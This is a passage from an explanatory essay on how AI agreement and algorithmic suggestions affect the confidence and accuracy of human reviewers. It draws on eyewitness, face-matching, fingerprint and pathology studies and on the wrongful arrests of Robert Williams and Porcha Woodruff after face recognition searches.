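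Wells had helped to discover the feedback effect, which is consistent with the view that confidence has some value as evidence before any feedback, because feedback can't reduce that value unless it exists.

Part of the disagreement is about statistics. A 2014 brief by the American Psychological Association cited average correlations between confidence and accuracy ranging from little more than 0 to 0.29. But the correlation can be low even when the most confident witnesses are very reliable. Suppose 200 witnesses identify someone. Twenty are very sure, and 19 of them are right. The other 180 are less sure, and 108 of them are right. The correlation between being very sure and being right is only about 0.22, but a detective who hears from one of the twenty can be 95% confident in the identification.

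A more practical objection is that real lineups often fall short of the pristine conditions. In a 2013 national survey that Smalarz cites, only 31% of US police agencies used double-blind lineups. Colloff and colleagues found that unfair lineups made witnesses less accurate at every level of confidence. Wixted and Wells accept the objection and say their conclusion does not yet apply in places that have not reformed their procedures. Bell and colleagues list Berkowitz and Frenda, Fitzgerald, Smith and Smalarz among the researchers who still dispute how strong the relationship between confidence and accuracy is and exactly when it holds.

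Researchers have also tested the claim on real police lineups, where the suspect's guilt is uncertain. A 2016 study with the Houston Police Department fitted a signal detection model to the witnesses' choices. It estimated that 65% of the lineups contained an innocent suspect, but that highly confident identifications were still very reliable. Critics worried that unfair lineups and other biases had distorted these estimates.

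In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) compared the Houston data with a laboratory experiment that copied the main features of the police procedure. In the laboratory, the researchers could calculate accuracy directly, and the two studies led to similar conclusions. When witnesses had a poor view, for example from a long distance, far fewer were highly confident, but those few were still accurate. Whether this holds under extremely poor conditions is unresolved.

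The comparison supports the 2017 position, although it comes from one of that position's authors and its Houston side still depends on a model. It does not support trusting confident witnesses in general, because it concerns what witnesses say at the lineup, not in court.

### How much certainty does agreement justify?

A reviewer who learns that an AI system agrees with them is in a similar position to a witness who learns that most people gave the same answer. But unlike a remark about a witness's view, an AI's agreement can be evidence that the reviewer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent the two judgments are, as in the laptop case.

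Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task, where both answers are equally likely to be correct, and an AI is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. They therefore agree in 62% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 56 out of every 62 of those, or about 90%.

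If the reviewer always copies the AI, the two always agree, and their shared answer is right 80% of the time, just like the AI's. If the reviewer copies the AI in a random half of cases and judges the rest independently, the accuracy of their shared answers falls between what full copying and full independence would give.

| How the reviewer works | How often the two agree | How often the shared answer is right |
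|---|---|---|
| Judges every case independently | 62% | 90% |
| Copies the AI in half of cases | 81% | 84% |
| Copies the AI in every case | 100% | 80% |

Reviewers who copy the AI agree with it more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that it is right. Such a reviewer may feel 90% sure when only 80% confidence is justified. If the reviewer had judged independently, 90% would be justified, though the figure would be lower if the reviewer and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

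Disagreement should matter too. The independent reviewer and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, and the AI is right in about 63% of those. So the reviewer's confidence in their own answer should rise from 70% to 90% if the AI agrees and fall to about 37% if it disagrees. A sensible reviewer who finds that the AI disagrees would switch to its answer and be about 63% sure of it.

### What AI agreement does to reviewers' confidence

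The evidence about reviewers is much thinner than the evidence about witnesses. Twenty published studies with much the same design support the feedback effect. The research on reviewers consists of a handful of recent experiments that used different tasks and scales, and most of the participants were members of the public rather than people who check AI output for a living. Many of these experiments measured only whether confidence rose, without establishing how much it should have risen.

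*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests. Its 81 participants read short descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and answered again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so that half agreed with the participant's choice and half contradicted it.

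After agreement, average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42. After contradiction, it fell only from 4.42 to 4.34, although participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of these trials. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference. The researchers interpret the imbalance as confirmation bias, the tendency of people to give more weight to information that supports their existing beliefs.

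The small average fall in confidence after contradiction is weaker evidence of bias than it looks because, as the calculation above shows, someone who switches to a better-informed adviser's answer should end up nearly as sure as before. The participants who kept their diagnosis provide stronger evidence, since their confidence fell by only 0.36 points when the AI contradicted them, whereas agreement had added almost a full point. If they trusted the AI enough for its agreement to raise their confidence that much, its contradiction should have lowered it more. But these participants may have been the ones who trusted the AI least. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so we can't determine from the experiment whether a rating of 5.42 was too high.

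Experts may respond in a similar way. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI assistance. When the AI's figure matched an expert's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. This finding concerns the experts' estimates, not how sure they felt.

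Inflated confidence is easier to recognise when confidence rises and accuracy does not. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants labelled news items before and after seeing an AI's prediction and its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, while their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50%. When the AI's prediction completely contradicted the reference labels, participants' agreement with those labels fell from 26% to 18%, yet their confidence still rose. Some of the rise in confidence may come from considering the same item twice.

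The same rise in confidence can be justified if the AI is accurate enough. In the fact-checking task of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI always gave the correct answer, so participants' agreement with it was also their accuracy. That agreement rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and participants held their beliefs more strongly. Their added certainty had a sound basis, even if they could not have known that the AI was always right.

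At the other extreme, advice may be no better than a coin toss, and agreement with it warrants no extra certainty. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, with guidance that was correct exactly half the time. Participants were right 66% of the time, about as often as people in an earlier study without guidance, but their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. They rated their confidence once, after seeing the guidance, so we can't tell whether the guidance weakened that relationship. The results were similar when participants believed the guidance came from people.

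People's general confidence in their own ability can also rise. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) compared people who wrote plans with and without advice from a generative AI system. Those who had the advice gained more confidence in themselves during the task, and the gain was related to how heavily they relied on the advice. A quarter of the plans that people submitted after receiving advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text. Some participants may have been taking credit for work they had largely copied.

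### When several AIs agree

People can now ask several AI systems the same question, and a unanimous answer looks like strong evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice.

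When three AIs agreed, participants' confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points, depending on the task. When one of the three dissented, confidence fell by about 0.2. With five AIs, a single dissenter removed most of the rise.

If three AIs with 70% accuracy made independent mistakes, a unanimous answer would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 70% if they were copies of one another. The AIs in this experiment were somewhere in between, because they were different models trained on the same 500 cases. Unanimous panels were more accurate than split ones, so some extra confidence was reasonable. But participants often followed a unanimous panel when it was wrong. In the income task, those who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one.

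### When the AI states how sure it is

Many AI systems display a confidence figure with their answer, and that figure may affect people separately from the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. This difference is small, but it was a little larger than the difference in participants' confidence between cases where the AI's advice was right and those where it was wrong.

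In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a longer-lasting influence. They asked 270 people to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, in three rounds of 40 questions. Participants worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they saw an AI's prediction and its confidence. The AI's confidence and accuracy both averaged about 80%, while participants' accuracy without the AI was about 64%.

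During the second round, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. They gave each answer and confidence rating before seeing the AI's response to that question, so the influence must have carried over from earlier questions. A weaker influence remained in the third round, after the AI was removed. Some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which suggests that they were not just gaining confidence with practice. However, every participant worked with the AI, so the study cannot show how confidence would have changed without it.

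Most participants were already too confident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made them more overconfident. Their accuracy did not change. In the first round, the more confident participants were only slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. In the second and third rounds the correlation was close to zero, so confidence was of no use for deciding whose answers to trust.

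Unwarranted confidence can also make a reviewer less willing to accept a correction. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence least matched their accuracy were more likely to reject its correct advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern in 206 trials, from only 27 people, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. People least confident in their own answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, while the most confident did so 35.9% of the time.

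In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence shifted less towards the AI's when they were told after every question whether they had been right. Reviewers rarely get such feedback in their everyday work.

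## How does an algorithm's answer change what an examiner sees in an image?

A person who compares fingerprints or reads a scan has an advantage over a witness, because they can check a suggestion against the image in front of them. An algorithm's answer can still influence them in at least four ways. It can draw their attention to one part of the image, or to one candidate on a list. It can make them stop searching sooner. It can change how they interpret an ambiguous detail, such as a smudge that may be part of a fingerprint. It can also lower their threshold for saying "match" (lineup researchers call this threshold the criterion).

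Looking for longer may help a reviewer who stopped searching too soon, but it will do little for one who looked carefully and then accepted a weaker resemblance than they usually would.

### Changing the order of a fingerprint list

Police search fingerprint databases much as they search face databases. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a latent print (a mark from a crime scene) with the prints in a database and gives the examiner a list of candidates. When the list includes the right print, it is usually ranked first, so an examiner has good reason to expect the match at the top.

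The psychologist Itiel Dror and several colleagues tested how this ranking affects working examiners, and published the results in a 2011 report and a 2012 journal article. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes how 23 examiners received a total of 3,680 lists, with an average of 15 prints each, as part of their normal casework. The researchers varied the matching print's position from first to last, and some lists had no match.

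The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, whether they wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. Position mattered most when examiners compared the prints quickly. When they identified the wrong print, it tended to be near the top, sometimes with the right print further down. The scores of the matching prints made no detectable difference.

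This evidence is unusually strong because the participants were professionals doing their normal work and the researchers decided where each match appeared. The result for mistaken identifications is harder to interpret than the result for missed matches. If the wrong prints stayed in the software's order, those near the top also most resembled the latent print, and examiners might have mistaken them for matches wherever they appeared in the list.

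In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) discuss a proposal to hide the scores and shuffle the list. Based on Dror and Wertheim's results, shuffling the list should matter more than hiding the scores.

### Telling people that two faces match

Many face recognition tasks involve comparing two faces, as when an officer checks a traveller against a passport photo. In 2018 the psychologists Fysh and Bindemann showed participants pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", supposedly by a computer. The labels were right 60% of the time and wrong 20% of the time. Participants were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though they had been told to ignore it.

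Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, examined this effect more closely with 376 volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who failed to match or distinguish well-known celebrities. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs of unfamiliar faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and one was led to believe that a computer had made the decision, the other that a human had. Each pair was labelled "same" for about half of the volunteers in these two groups and "different" for the others, so the labels carried no information.

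The table shows how often volunteers leaned towards "same". The last column divides the second by the third to give a likelihood ratio.

| Label on the pair | Said "same" when the faces matched | Said "same" when they did not | Likelihood ratio of a "same" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

Volunteers were more likely to say "same" after seeing a "same" label than after a "different" label, whether or not the images matched. Most of the harm was on non-matching pairs, where mistaken matches rose from 17% to 25%. A "same" answer from someone who had read the "same" label was therefore weaker evidence than one from someone who had seen no label. Counting the label as a separate finding would be a further mistake.

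The shift was modest, averaging 0.39 of a point between the two labels. Howard and colleagues also describe it as a full step in the middle of the scale, enough to move a rating from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", so it would matter most for difficult pairs.

Volunteers followed answers attributed to a person as readily as those attributed to a computer, although more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). The effect may therefore depend little on whether people think the answer came from a machine.

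Face recognition systems calculate a similarity score before they give a verdict, and seeing the score may affect people differently from seeing only the verdict. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 pairs of faces. Only 10% were mismatches, because most travellers carry their own passport. Participants judged each pair first without help and then again after seeing a real system's answer, which was always correct. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

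The two groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more willing to say "match". Those who saw the score changed their confidence less for pairs the system had found borderline than for easy ones, while those who saw only the verdict changed theirs equally for both. Reviewers who see only a verdict can't tell which cases the system found borderline, and those are the cases where they should be most careful.

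It is less clear that the verdicts lowered anyone's threshold for saying "match". In a follow-up experiment, 111 people judged the same faces without any system, and their threshold did not differ significantly from that of the people who saw only verdicts. The people who saw scores were less inclined to say "match" than this group. The scores may have made people more cautious, and the verdicts may have had little effect on their threshold.

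### Random scores and random criminal records

A face search adds a choice between candidates, often with a score or some personal details beside each photograph. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the US public to act as face examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a real surveillance image with three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. They rated how similar each candidate looked to the person in the surveillance image, then picked one as the culprit or chose "none of them". The candidates were lookalikes from the internet, so every identification was wrong.

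In the first task, each candidate had a score of 98, 90 or 84. In the second, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had served in the military, and one was already in prison when the crime took place. The scores and histories were randomly assigned to the faces.

| Information beside the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of mistaken identifications |
|---|---|---|
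| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| Already in prison | 3.22 | 26.2% |

The scores changed the similarity ratings by a full point but had no visible effect on whom participants identified. A criminal record changed the ratings much less, and the overall effect of personal history on the ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Yet the man with the record received about half of all identifications.

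The experiment therefore neither shows nor rules out that a high score makes people identify the wrong man. Only 110 participants identified anyone in the first task, and with so few, even a split of 42%, 29% and 29% between the three scores would not have been statistically significant.

The two tasks also differed in the race of the faces, which were all white in the task with scores and all Black in the task with personal histories. Most participants were white, and people generally find it harder to identify faces of another race. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that this difficulty may have made participants more open to suggestion in the task with Black faces, though a story may also be more persuasive than a number, and their design cannot separate the two explanations.

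The candidates' positions, rather than their scores, could explain the change in similarity ratings in the first task, because the candidate with the score of 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third. This is a serious possibility, since Dror and Wertheim found that position influenced fingerprint examiners and scores did not.

Participants may not have read the information carefully. When asked at the end to pick out the true statements from six about the candidates, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else but kept them all. Inattention usually hides effects rather than creates them, so it doesn't account for the influence of the criminal record. It may explain why being in prison, a perfect alibi, didn't protect a candidate, since some participants may have noticed the word "prison" and missed the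 date.

The experiment also never included the culprit on the list, so it doesn't show what happens when he is there. On real lists, a high score often points to the right person.

### Accepting wrong answers and overruling right ones

Organisations usually justify human review by saying that people will catch the system's mistakes. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested this in five experiments with 608 people in the UK. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84, most of them with a system's answer on the screen, while a control group continued alone. A real face recognition system had got every pair right, so the researchers created mistakes by reversing its answer on some of them. In most of the experiments, they chose the pairs for which its answers were least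 certain.

In the first experiment, the simulated system was right 97.6% of the time, and participants knew this figure. Its help raised their accuracy from 75.5% to 83.5%, while the control group did not improve. But participants would have done much better by copying the system's answers.

Participants' final answers were wrong 16.5% of the time, while the system was wrong only 2.4% of the time. Even if participants had accepted all of the system's mistakes, those would explain only 2.4 of the 16.5 percentage points, so in at least 14 of every 100 cases they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This rate may be higher than it would be at work, because the instructions told participants to correct the system whenever they thought it was mistaken.

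Participants often failed to correct the system when it was wrong. On the pairs it mislabelled, their accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower for matching faces and 15 points lower for non-matching ones than when people judged those pairs without help. These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs, but accuracy also fell in a later experiment, where the researchers made the system mislabel the easiest pairs, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own.

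Participants did not follow the system blindly. A system that was right only 54.8% of the time, little better than chance, left their accuracy unchanged, whether the researchers disclosed this figure or said only that the system would be right on "most" trials. Participants seem to have had some sense of whether the system was good in general, but much less of whether it was right about a particular pair.

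People and software tend to find the same faces difficult. For matching pairs, Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between the similarity score the real system gave two faces and how often people recognised them as the same person. The correlation was weaker for non-matching pairs. When software gets a difficult matching pair wrong, the reviewer is therefore often looking at a pair that people also get wrong. Because of these shared errors, agreement between the reviewer and the software is weaker evidence than it would be if their judgments were independent.

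Later experiments have mostly repeated these findings. In Mueller and colleagues' study, nobody reached 100% accuracy, although the system was perfect and participants knew that it had been right more than 99.9% of the time on similar tests. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* concludes that algorithms outperform most people even when those people have the algorithm's help. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, however, a few of the 160 participants scored perfectly with the help of a system that was right 95% of the time, so they must have corrected all its mistakes and overruled none of its correct answers.

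### Counting tumour cells and searching X-rays

Pathologists often estimate quantities, so an AI's answer can shift their estimates part of the way towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's figure on the screen. In each session, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

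The AI improved the experts' overall performance. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong number from it. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% rate is close to the 6% to 11% that a review of other medical specialties found, mostly in tasks that did not involve images.

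Some of the 7% may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, don't always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without help to measure that variation.

Researchers often use the weight of advice to measure how much a suggestion changes a person's estimate. If I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is their final estimate, the weight is (F − I) / (A − I). For example, if a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

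In a related statistical model by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. Its influence grew under time pressure, though the expert's estimate still counted slightly more. They call this anchoring, but it is sensible to give equal weight to two independent, equally good estimates, and the researchers note that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational for sound, independent advice. People usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The AI's influence does harm when its figure is worse than the expert's, and the experts could not always tell when it was.

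Radiologists have to find an abnormality before they can judge it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment in which people searched medical X-rays. Time pressure made unaided participants less accurate, and a reliable automated aid reduced this harm. But participants with the aid also searched the X-rays less when they were short of time. Searching less is efficient as long as the aid finds everything. If the aid misses a tumour, a reader who has searched less is more likely to make an error of omission by missing it too.

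### Attention, search, interpretation or threshold?

Fysh and Bindemann thought that labels drew people's attention away from the faces. If so, labels should make people worse at distinguishing matching from non-matching pairs. Howard and colleagues tested this using d′, a standard measure of discriminability that is 0 when someone cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart and rises as they improve. It was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with the "different" label and 1.24 with the "same" label, with overlapping margins of error. But the threshold for saying "same" was clearly lower with the "same" label than with the "different" one. The labels mainly changed how much resemblance people required to say "same", although the experiment was too small to rule out a slight loss of discriminability.

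Attention probably matters more when there is a list to work through. In the study of fingerprint lists, examiners spent longer on whichever print came first, according to Stewart and Kukucka's summary. The missed matches also suggest that some examiners looked only briefly at prints lower down. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners during 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners missed an identification that most of their colleagues made, they had usually spent less time on the prints and looked at fewer regions. The study did not involve an algorithm, and a short look may be the result of a decision as well as its cause. Still, we would expect the same pattern if a low position on a list leads examiners to give up early.

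In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again without another look. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but it fell on the pairs the system got wrong. The verdict could not have made them look at different features or search less thoroughly, because they gave their second answer from memory, like witnesses who have heard someone else's opinion.

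Much of this change looks like unsure participants deferring to the system. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where they had been guessing, 16% where they had answered "probably" and 6.7% where they had answered "definitely". When it was wrong, the figures were almost the same, at 33%, 15.4% and 6.7%.

It is much harder to establish whether a suggestion changes how an image looks. Suppose someone says "same" whenever two faces seem more than 5 out of 10 alike. A label that makes every pair seem one point more alike will have the same effect on their answers as one that lowers their threshold from 5 to 4. Both appear as a change in threshold in signal detection analysis, so Howard and colleagues' results fit either explanation. Stewart and Kukucka's similarity ratings seem to measure perception more directly, but a participant may raise a rating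 because the computer's score was high, even if the faces look no more alike to them.

The best hint that suggestion can change perception comes from work on poor-quality prints. Fraser-MacKenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013), in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, asked fingerprint examiners whether a latent print was good enough to use, showing it either alone or beside another print. Examiners were more inclined to call the latent print suitable when it appeared beside a print from a different finger, even if the latent print was highly unsuitable. A lower threshold for saying "match" cannot explain this, because the examiners were judging the print's quality. They may have used the clear print to make sense of the unclear one.

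Gibb and Riemen also warn that in AFIS work, an examiner who starts from a clear reference print and works backwards may try to confirm features that do not exist in the mark, especially where the mark is distorted. Every candidate on an AFIS list, whatever its score or position, gives the examiner a clear print to work backwards from.

The four mechanisms can work together. In the laptop case, the reviewer might only glance at the blurred ears because the score was 98, interpret their outline with the licence photograph in mind, and accept a resemblance that would otherwise have seemed too weak.

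### Does expertise protect?

Trained fingerprint examiners make few false identifications. When 156 of them compared latent prints with the results of searches in an FBI database, they wrongly declared a match for 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly ruled one out for 4.2% of the matching pairs. An algorithm's suggestion is less likely to cause an error if the examiner can usually tell whether the prints match.

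But expertise does not prevent this influence. The 23 examiners influenced by the order of a list were professionals. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, which Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The effect was stronger for difficult prints, which are the most likely to need an expert.

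Suggestion does not always push experts towards error. In another experiment, some fingerprint experts believed that an internationally recognised examiner had already reached a conclusion about the prints. They gave fewer definite conclusions than a control group and made fewer mistakes. They may have suspected a test, or the examiner's reputation may have made them more careful. An expert who feels pressure to agree can also respond by avoiding a definite conclusion.

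Few studies have compared experts and novices directly. In 2025, Stewart and Kukucka knew of only one in forensic science. In that study, misleading information about a mock crime scene influenced experienced investigators as much as it did students. The study did not involve an algorithm, so it is indirect evidence about AI review.

The medical evidence is more encouraging. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Lower reliance isn't quite the same as protection, though, because the AI improved performance overall, and experts who rely on it less may also reject more of its good advice.

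Natural ability may matter more than time in the job, though the evidence is mixed. In *Trust in automation*, participants who were good at matching faces on their own tended to do best with the system's help. Mueller and colleagues found that people who were more accurate alone achieved a larger share of the improvement still possible for them, but Carragher and Hancock found no such relationship in their first experiment. All these participants were members of the public, so the results do not show how forensic facial examiners, who are among the best at this task, would respond to a system's mistakes.

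Many people who match faces for a living have no special skill at it. Carragher and Hancock describe a test in which passport officers were, on average, no more accurate than untrained participants. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. In another study they describe, students and professional passport reviewers looked through lists of eight candidates from a commercial face recognition system. Both groups were wrong more than half the time, although the reviewers used such a system every day.

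Reviewers of police searches may not be trained either. According to a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which Stewart and Kukucka cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in facial comparison.

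## Why is a witness's agreement with a face-recognition match weak support?

After an analyst chooses a face from the software's candidate list, police often show that person's photograph to an eyewitness. If the witness picks it, their agreement is weak support for the match, because the software chose this person for looking like the culprit, and witnesses pick people for the same reason. The two findings are therefore not independent, even though the witness has usually not seen the software's score and may not know that anyone ran a search.

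### From the search to the warrant

Suppose a camera films a thief whom the police have never arrested, and an analyst searches a database of arrest photographs. The thief is not in the database, but the software still returns the most similar faces. How similar they are depends partly on the size of the database. Suppose also that one person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a witness. If the police suspect an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his appearance, he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being such a lookalike. A database of five million people contains about 50 lookalikes, and the software is designed to put them at the top of its list.

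The analyst then compares the candidates with the probe image. Goldberg notes in *You Can See My Face, Why Can’t I?* (2021) that an analyst may choose the wrong person when the right one is on the list, or find a match when the right one is missing. In the second case, the analyst will probably choose whoever looks most like the thief. The software has already selected the candidates for resemblance as a computer measures it, and the analyst's choice adds a second selection for resemblance as people see it.

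An officer puts the chosen photograph in a lineup with five fillers from a much smaller collection than the one the software searched. The suspect probably looks more like the thief than any filler does, and witnesses tend to pick the closest face. Even if no one lies or hints at the answer, a detective can then ask a judge for an arrest warrant, reporting that face recognition matched the man and that a witness identified him.

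### Suspicion based on appearance

The psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald gives a more general account of this weakness in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026), a set of slides for a talk. He argues that an eyewitness identification is less reliable when police are investigating a suspect because of the suspect's appearance than when the suspicion began with something else, such as a fingerprint or a dog that led officers to a house.

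If a face-recognition match is wrong, the resemblance that misled the software can also mislead a witness, so the witness's agreement is weak support for the match. A wrong fingerprint match, by contrast, gives no reason to expect the suspect to look like the culprit. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, investigators wrongly matched Ouhnane Daoud's fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. A witness who had seen Daoud would have picked Mayfield from a lineup only by a second, unrelated coincidence.

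Besides face searches, police find such suspects through composite sketches and through victims who believe they have spotted their attacker in the street. Fitzgerald gives the example of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whom one victim identified in the street and four more then identified in police lineups. A man who looks enough like the attacker to fool one victim may well fool the others, so the agreement of five victims, normally very strong evidence, was weaker here.

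A double-blind lineup does not solve this problem, because witnesses don't need the officer's help to notice which photograph looks most like the culprit. Warning them that the culprit may be absent should help somewhat, but even a cautious witness may mistake a lookalike for the culprit.

Choosing better fillers also solves only part of the problem. The recommended method relies on the witness recognising the culprit by details missing from the description, but an innocent lookalike may share those details. Officers could instead look for fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does, but witnesses would then fail to pick some guilty suspects.

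### The lookalike calculation

In this invented example, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, an innocent lookalike 25% of the time, and an ordinary innocent suspect, who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, 5% of the time. A pick therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/5 = 12 if the innocent suspects in such lineups are ordinary, but only 60/25 = 2.4 if they are lookalikes.

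If 100 lineups contain a guilty suspect and 100 contain an innocent one, the odds of guilt are even before the witness looks. When the innocent suspects are ordinary, witnesses pick 60 guilty suspects and 5 innocent ones, so 92% of the suspects they pick are guilty. When the innocent suspects are lookalikes, witnesses still pick 60 guilty suspects but also pick 25 innocent ones, and the share falls to 71%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for when only one in ten suspects is guilty.

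| Innocent suspects are | Likelihood ratio of a pick | Probability of guilt, starting from even odds | Probability of guilt, starting from 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 92% | 57% |
| Lookalikes | 2.4 | 71% | 21% |

The starting odds already reflect the search result. A detective who goes from even odds to 92% therefore counts the resemblance twice, first as the reason for suspecting the man and again as part of the reason the witness picked him. Even odds may also be too high when the search returns dozens of faces, since at most one can be right. If the true starting probability is 1 in 10, a suspect the witness picks is still probably innocent.

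How often witnesses pick real lookalikes varies by case. Software that starts from a blurred image may find someone who resembles the image but not the thief. A witness who saw the thief clearly might then reject the suspect easily, and the ratio for a pick would stay close to 12. If the witness can't tell the suspect from the thief, they will pick the suspect 60% of the time whether or not he is the thief, and the ratio will be 1. The witness's memory is useful to the extent that it includes details the camera missed.

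### Robert Williams

In Robert Williams's case, the person who looked at the lineup knew nothing about the theft beyond what the camera had recorded. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the ACLU's page about the lawsuit it brought for him, someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit in 2018. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match.

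Detroit police made a six-photograph lineup with Williams as the suspect and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola, who had not been at the store that day and had only watched the video. The contractor picked Williams, and a detective applied for a warrant without telling the judge important facts about how weak the search result and the lineup were. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face recognition match.

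The contractor was a second reviewer of the same footage, not an eyewitness to the theft. Whatever made Williams look like the thief in the still could have had the same effect on the contractor. The contractor also had to rely on memory, whereas an analyst with both pictures on a screen could have compared them directly.

The fillers made a mistaken identification more likely. In an expert report for the lawsuit, quoted in the ACLU's brief for Porcha Woodruff, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera noted that the software had chosen Williams from millions of photographs, whereas the police took the fillers from a collection of saved pictures. She thought it "highly probable" that Williams looked more like the thief than any filler did. The case ended in 2024 with a settlement that restricts how Detroit police may use face recognition.

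### Porcha Woodruff

Woodruff's case is a better test of Fitzgerald's argument because the witness had been present at the crime. Detroit police investigating a carjacking wanted to identify a woman in a video from a petrol station. Her hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline, and she was looking to one side. The face-recognition search covered a Michigan database that had held more than five million arrest photographs several years earlier. It returned the 73 candidates mentioned above, and the police took an interest in Woodruff, whose photograph dated from 2019.

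According to the ACLU, it is not known whether the woman in the video had ever had an arrest photograph taken in Michigan. If she had not, none of the 73 candidates was her.

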